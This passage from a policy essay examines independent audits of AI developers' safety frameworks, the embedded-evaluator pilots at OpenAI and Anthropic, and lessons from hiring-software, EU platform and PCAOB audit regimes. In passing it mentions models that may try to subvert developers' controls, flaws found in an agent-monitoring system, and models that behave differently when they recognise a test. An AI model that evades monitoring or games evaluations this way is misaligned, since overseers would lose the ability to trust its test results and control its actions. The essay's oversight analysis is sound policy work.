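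Interviews are particularly easy to spoil. If the company chooses the interviewees, it can leave out the engineer who knows about the filter. Employees may also keep quiet to protect their jobs, or because they aren't sure what their confidentiality agreements allow. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting and clear instructions from management about what staff may share.

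OpenAI's employees may have become more cautious about talking to outside evaluators after the company dismissed three of their colleagues in October 2026. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dispute gives other employees a reason to avoid evaluators.

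Companies object that deep access creates a risk of leaks. The objection is serious because a stolen model would no longer have its developer's safeguards, and a rival could profit from even a few details about how a company trains its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

But companies already let outsiders see valuable secrets, for example when they negotiate a merger. An AI developer can make auditors read documents on its premises, record which files they open and divide the most sensitive material among several people. Software that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

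Some protections would make an audit worse. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one idea under discussion is for a developer's employees to watch evaluators as they work. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake while a colleague watches, and a company that sees an auditor's private test questions could train its next model on them. Another idea is to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would reduce the already small supply of evaluators.

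### Independence and competence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending heavily on any one client, so that they don't write lenient reports for fear of losing it. In other fields, a typical warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. An audit firm that specializes in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that because it has so few potential clients.

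They also propose that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. At AAL-3, the money for the audit must come from someone other than the company under audit. They urge progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. But Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Government-assigned auditors, paid through a fee on developers, would avoid this problem.

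Strict independence rules make it harder to find competent people, since many experts have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would let such people advise on narrow technical questions, with disclosure, while someone independent leads the audit and signs the report. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the lead auditor must know enough to notice bad advice.

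An auditor may have to use AI to read millions of messages, but then needs time to check a sample by hand. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack as saying they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. One of them said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

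Governments could begin with the few largest developers and extend the duty as more people learn the work.

### Timing and repeat checks

In the example, an audit in May could reveal that the filter was weak but couldn't prevent the April release. To prevent that, the auditor would have to rerun the test before the release, and the company would have to wait for the result. Developers will resist this if an audit can delay a launch by weeks. They could reduce the delay by letting auditors prepare while the model is still in training.

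An audit that checks only the finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a check couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

An audit can also go out of date within days. If the company loosened its filter in June because customers complained about blocked requests, the April result would no longer describe the product. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking slow-changing matters, like governance, once or twice a year. New models and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, while software monitored changes in filters and settings. An auditor's approval would lapse if the conditions it was based on changed.

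This requires a rule about which changes matter, and the industry hasn't agreed on one. In the example, the auditor could specify that the 1,000 requests must be rerun after any change to the filter. A computer could rerun them quickly.

### A public body that acts on the findings

Homewood and colleagues wrote about voluntary reviews, so they let the company decide whether a bad result delays anything. A company under commercial pressure could learn from the auditor that it had broken its deployment rule and carry on anyway.

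Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would help with careless auditors but wouldn't make a developer repair its filter.

To enforce a developer's safety rules, a regulator needs power over the developer. It should receive the full audit report, because a redacted version may omit evidence the regulator needs to bring a case. The regulator should also set a deadline for repairs and be able to suspend deployment if the developer misses it.

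### What outside reviewers have delivered

In 2025 outsiders mostly tested models rather than checking whether companies followed their frameworks. British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them, but it isn't independent. Neither company audited the other's internal decisions.

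OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Such assessments are useful, but because the company makes the claims, it decides much of what the assessor looks at.

Outside reviewers got more access in 2026. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

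OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The reviewers weren't free to disclose the redactions. The review probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, but with these limits, outsiders can't judge how good it is now.

In September, Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. Amodei says the embedded work had begun by November.

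Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators control their own conclusions and decide what to publish if they have worked with the company before. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators, so readers of an approved report can't know whether Anthropic would have approved a damning one.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The organisations have different tasks:

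- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and plans a separate assessment of its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

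As announced, none of these is a general check on whether OpenAI follows its safety frameworks. Apollo's work could still produce evidence about loss of control, the risk that the Midas Project's complaint focuses on.

Apollo has published the most about its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

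The pilot has the duration and some of the access of an AAL-2 audit, but it covers only agreed claims, models and periods. It can't finish before mid-March 2027, though the first of Apollo's two planned reports could come sooner.

Researchers have criticised OpenAI for offering less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one who pointed out that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessor groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

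Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an employee can normally message a colleague without the company's approval.

### Cost and false comfort

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Company staff would also have to spend time on interviews and legal checks.

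The companies that SB 53 counts as large can easily afford this. The objection is stronger for small developers, because some costs don't shrink with the company. A regulator could require only AAL-1 from them, or exempt those whose models are well behind the frontier.

Passing an audit can give false comfort, because the auditor may have missed something or the company's rule may have been weak. Tests of the models are also unreliable. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not reflect how they behave outside one.

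To make an audit less likely to mislead people, auditors can state the assurance level, the parts of the company they didn't examine, and the date or change that would make the result expire. Many customers will still see only the words "independently audited" in an advertisement. A regulator could forbid companies to advertise an audit without stating its assurance level and main exceptions, as it might police any other misleading claim.

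Companies and their customers can also have a false sense of security without an audit. OpenAI was already relying on its monitoring system, which had vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood later found.

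## What existing audit mandates have achieved

Audits of AI safety frameworks are too new to have much of a record, but other laws already force companies to hire independent auditors. New York City requires audits of hiring software, the EU of the largest online platforms, and the United States of public companies' accounts. Only the auditors of accounts face regular inspections by a public body.

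### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. Every year, an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

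In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, reports 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, and the law was a few months old, so the figures may not hold for the whole city today.

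Outsiders can't tell how many of the roughly 95% of these employers that appear to have broken the law actually did, because they can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a tool's score. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit.

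An employer that has posted nothing may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because they could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers appear to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, since a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the penalty for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The posted audits therefore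 probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. But candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about, and the city lost many of the complaints people tried to make. When the State Comptroller's auditors tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

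The Comptroller published these findings in December 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department knew it lacked technical expertise but made little use of another city office that had agreed to help.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and more technical staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). These changes should help it find bad audits, but employers will still be able to decide for themselves that they don't need an audit.

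The law has changed some employers' conduct. One told the Cornell researchers that it avoided automated tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere. It is unknown whether hiring there has become fairer, because employers with the worst audit results are the least likely to publish them.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which is separate from the AI Act, covers content and advertising on online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes a list of the services that meet this threshold, which avoids New York's problem.

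Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to write an implementation report. It may reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe anything it has done instead.

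The companies published the first audits in late 2024. Of the 19 services, 18 received adverse or qualified overall results, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. A qualified result means the auditor found the company compliant except on certain points.

Auditors were much more lenient on the Act's most ambitious duties, which require companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports and found that most conclusions on these duties were positive, with or without comments, and that only X, Elon Musk's social network, received negative ones.

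Auditors had no settled benchmark for a good risk assessment, so they mostly checked whether the company had a process and had documented it. For example, a company must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They would have had to decide what "critical" means to say that a company should have assessed a particular feature. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of the benchmarks in the audit reports came from the platforms themselves.

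Even on narrower duties, auditors seldom tested the algorithms in depth. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on matters like the ban on using profiles of children to target advertising, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors had borrowed their techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching a process at a single moment.

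Those techniques can miss a false statement by the system itself. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations for recommending videos. Accounts that had never commented were told "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. An auditor who checked only that TikTok gives explanations would have found nothing wrong. Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors also create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them.

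In the second round of audits, the content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*. KPMG itself audits some of the platforms. Auditors are evidently willing to criticise their clients, at least on some subjects.

### X's auditor and the €120 million fine

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but it never produced the assessment.

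X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was already investigating it and might interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired a new auditor, BDO. Following guidance from an industry group that includes the biggest audit firms, BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Four other services had received no opinion on systemic risk in the first round for the same reason.

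The industry group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. This is a fair reason for caution, but an auditor can still say what its own evidence shows. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Whatever the motive, the public loses an independent opinion in the cases that concern the Commission most.

Companies may lawfully change auditors, and regular rotation can make auditors more independent. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds. But every auditor knows that the company pays it and can replace it. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors become too dependent on a platform to judge it fairly.

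On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. It had opened the investigation in 2023, before any of these audits existed, and it based the fine on its own findings. As far as the public record shows, no audit has led to a penalty under the Act. The Commission may still use the audit reports to decide what to investigate, and in its rules for the audits it describes them as an important tool of supervision.

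### American company accounts after Sarbanes-Oxley

In 2001 and 2002 the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed after their auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved false accounts. American auditors at the time largely supervised themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise them. The Board is legally a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget and rules.

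A firm must register with the Board before it can audit a public company in the United States. The Board writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work, and can fine a firm or revoke its registration. Public companies and brokers fund the Board through a compulsory fee.

The Board inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its staff choose some of a firm's audits and examine the files. They report a serious deficiency if the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on Deloitte.

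The Board also criticises firms' quality controls, but it keeps these criticisms private for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems to the Board's satisfaction within that time. The PCAOB (2026) published one such set of criticisms in March because the firm had missed the deadline. The threat of publication gives a firm a strong reason to repair its controls, even without a fine or a lawsuit.

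The table shows how often inspectors found serious deficiencies in audits by the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

| Year of inspection | Inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
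| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller audit firms do worse than larger ones. The PCAOB found faults in 46% of the audits it inspected across all firms in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a rate of 66% for inspected audits of brokerage firms in 2025. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. They are still high for a profession that has detailed standards and has been inspected for two decades.

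The sharp fall in deficient audits in 2025 is hard to interpret. At Ernst & Young, they fell from 18 of 64 to three of 64. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have become much better, or the Board may have become more lenient. The post favors leniency as the explanation but calls this speculation, since the inspection process is confidential. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the profession's own Center for Audit Quality, credits the firms with meaningful progress.

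Better evidence that inspections matter comes from countries that refused to let the Board inspect their auditors. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the Board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect. He found no such difference before the inspections began.

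### The Board's weaker position

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the Board's members. The SEC (2026) also cut the Board's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million.

The Board took far fewer disciplinary actions after its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit-related actions in 2025 before she left and five afterwards. The Board imposed over 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties while she was chair.

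The PCAOB's current chair, Jim Logothetis, spent forty years at Ernst & Young (SEC, 2026). He took office in February 2026 and plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The Board also planned to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But Logothetis also wants a permanent programme for inspecting brokerages' auditors.

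The SEC is hiring staff for its own group on auditing violations. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) speculates that this group could take over the Board's enforcement work. Auditors would then still face a public enforcer, but inspections would matter less if the group didn't act on their findings.

### Who checks the auditors

| | Hiring software | Online platforms | Company accounts |
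|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor applies | A formula for impact ratios, with no pass mark | Legal duties, some very broad | Detailed accounting and auditing standards |
| Who regularly inspects the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | The PCAOB |
| Penalty for a careless auditor | None under this law | None under this law | A fine or loss of registration |
| Penalty for the audited company | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Fines, and prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts |

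Large penalties for the audited company don't make up for weak supervision of the auditor. A platform can face a far larger fine than a New York employer, yet X could ignore its auditor's advice and replace that auditor. Precise standards aren't enough either, because employers could withhold unfavourable impact ratios, which are simple to calculate, when the city rarely looked for them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, tested the effect of making auditors less dependent on their clients. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. In the experiment, some factories instead used randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked by other inspectors.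 These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Illinois's SB 315 requires none of them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gujarat's inspectors could check an auditor's work by measuring the same smoke, and an accountant can ask a bank whether a client has the money it claims. By contrast, there is no agreed way to measure the risk that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. An auditor can confirm that a filter blocked 993 of 1,000 harmful requests, but has no accepted method for turning that figure into the chance of a deadly attack. Two competent auditors could therefore agree on every test result and still give risk estimates that differ tenfold.

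A body like the PCAOB could therefore inspect only part of AI auditors' work. It could check whether an auditor had reviewed the logs, interviewed staff privately and reported the findings. It would have much more trouble deciding whether the auditor was right to call a model safe. Even for hiring software, where the formula is fixed, the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

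Financial regulators also learn from failure, because a company with false accounts often runs out of money eventually, and investigators can then see what its auditor missed. The Board can also compare hundreds of audits a year, while an AI regulator would have only a few. AI catastrophes are too rare to learn from.

An audit of accounts also covers a year that has already ended, whereas an AI audit can go out of date within days.

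An audit mandate is easier to enforce for AI in one respect, because Illinois defines large developers by computing power and revenue, so the state can work out which companies need an audit and notice when one is missing. But a safety framework can allow the same discretion that undermined New York's law, because the developer often decides whether a model has reached the threshold for stricter safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor who checks only the models a developer has placed above a threshold would never examine a decision like OpenAI's.
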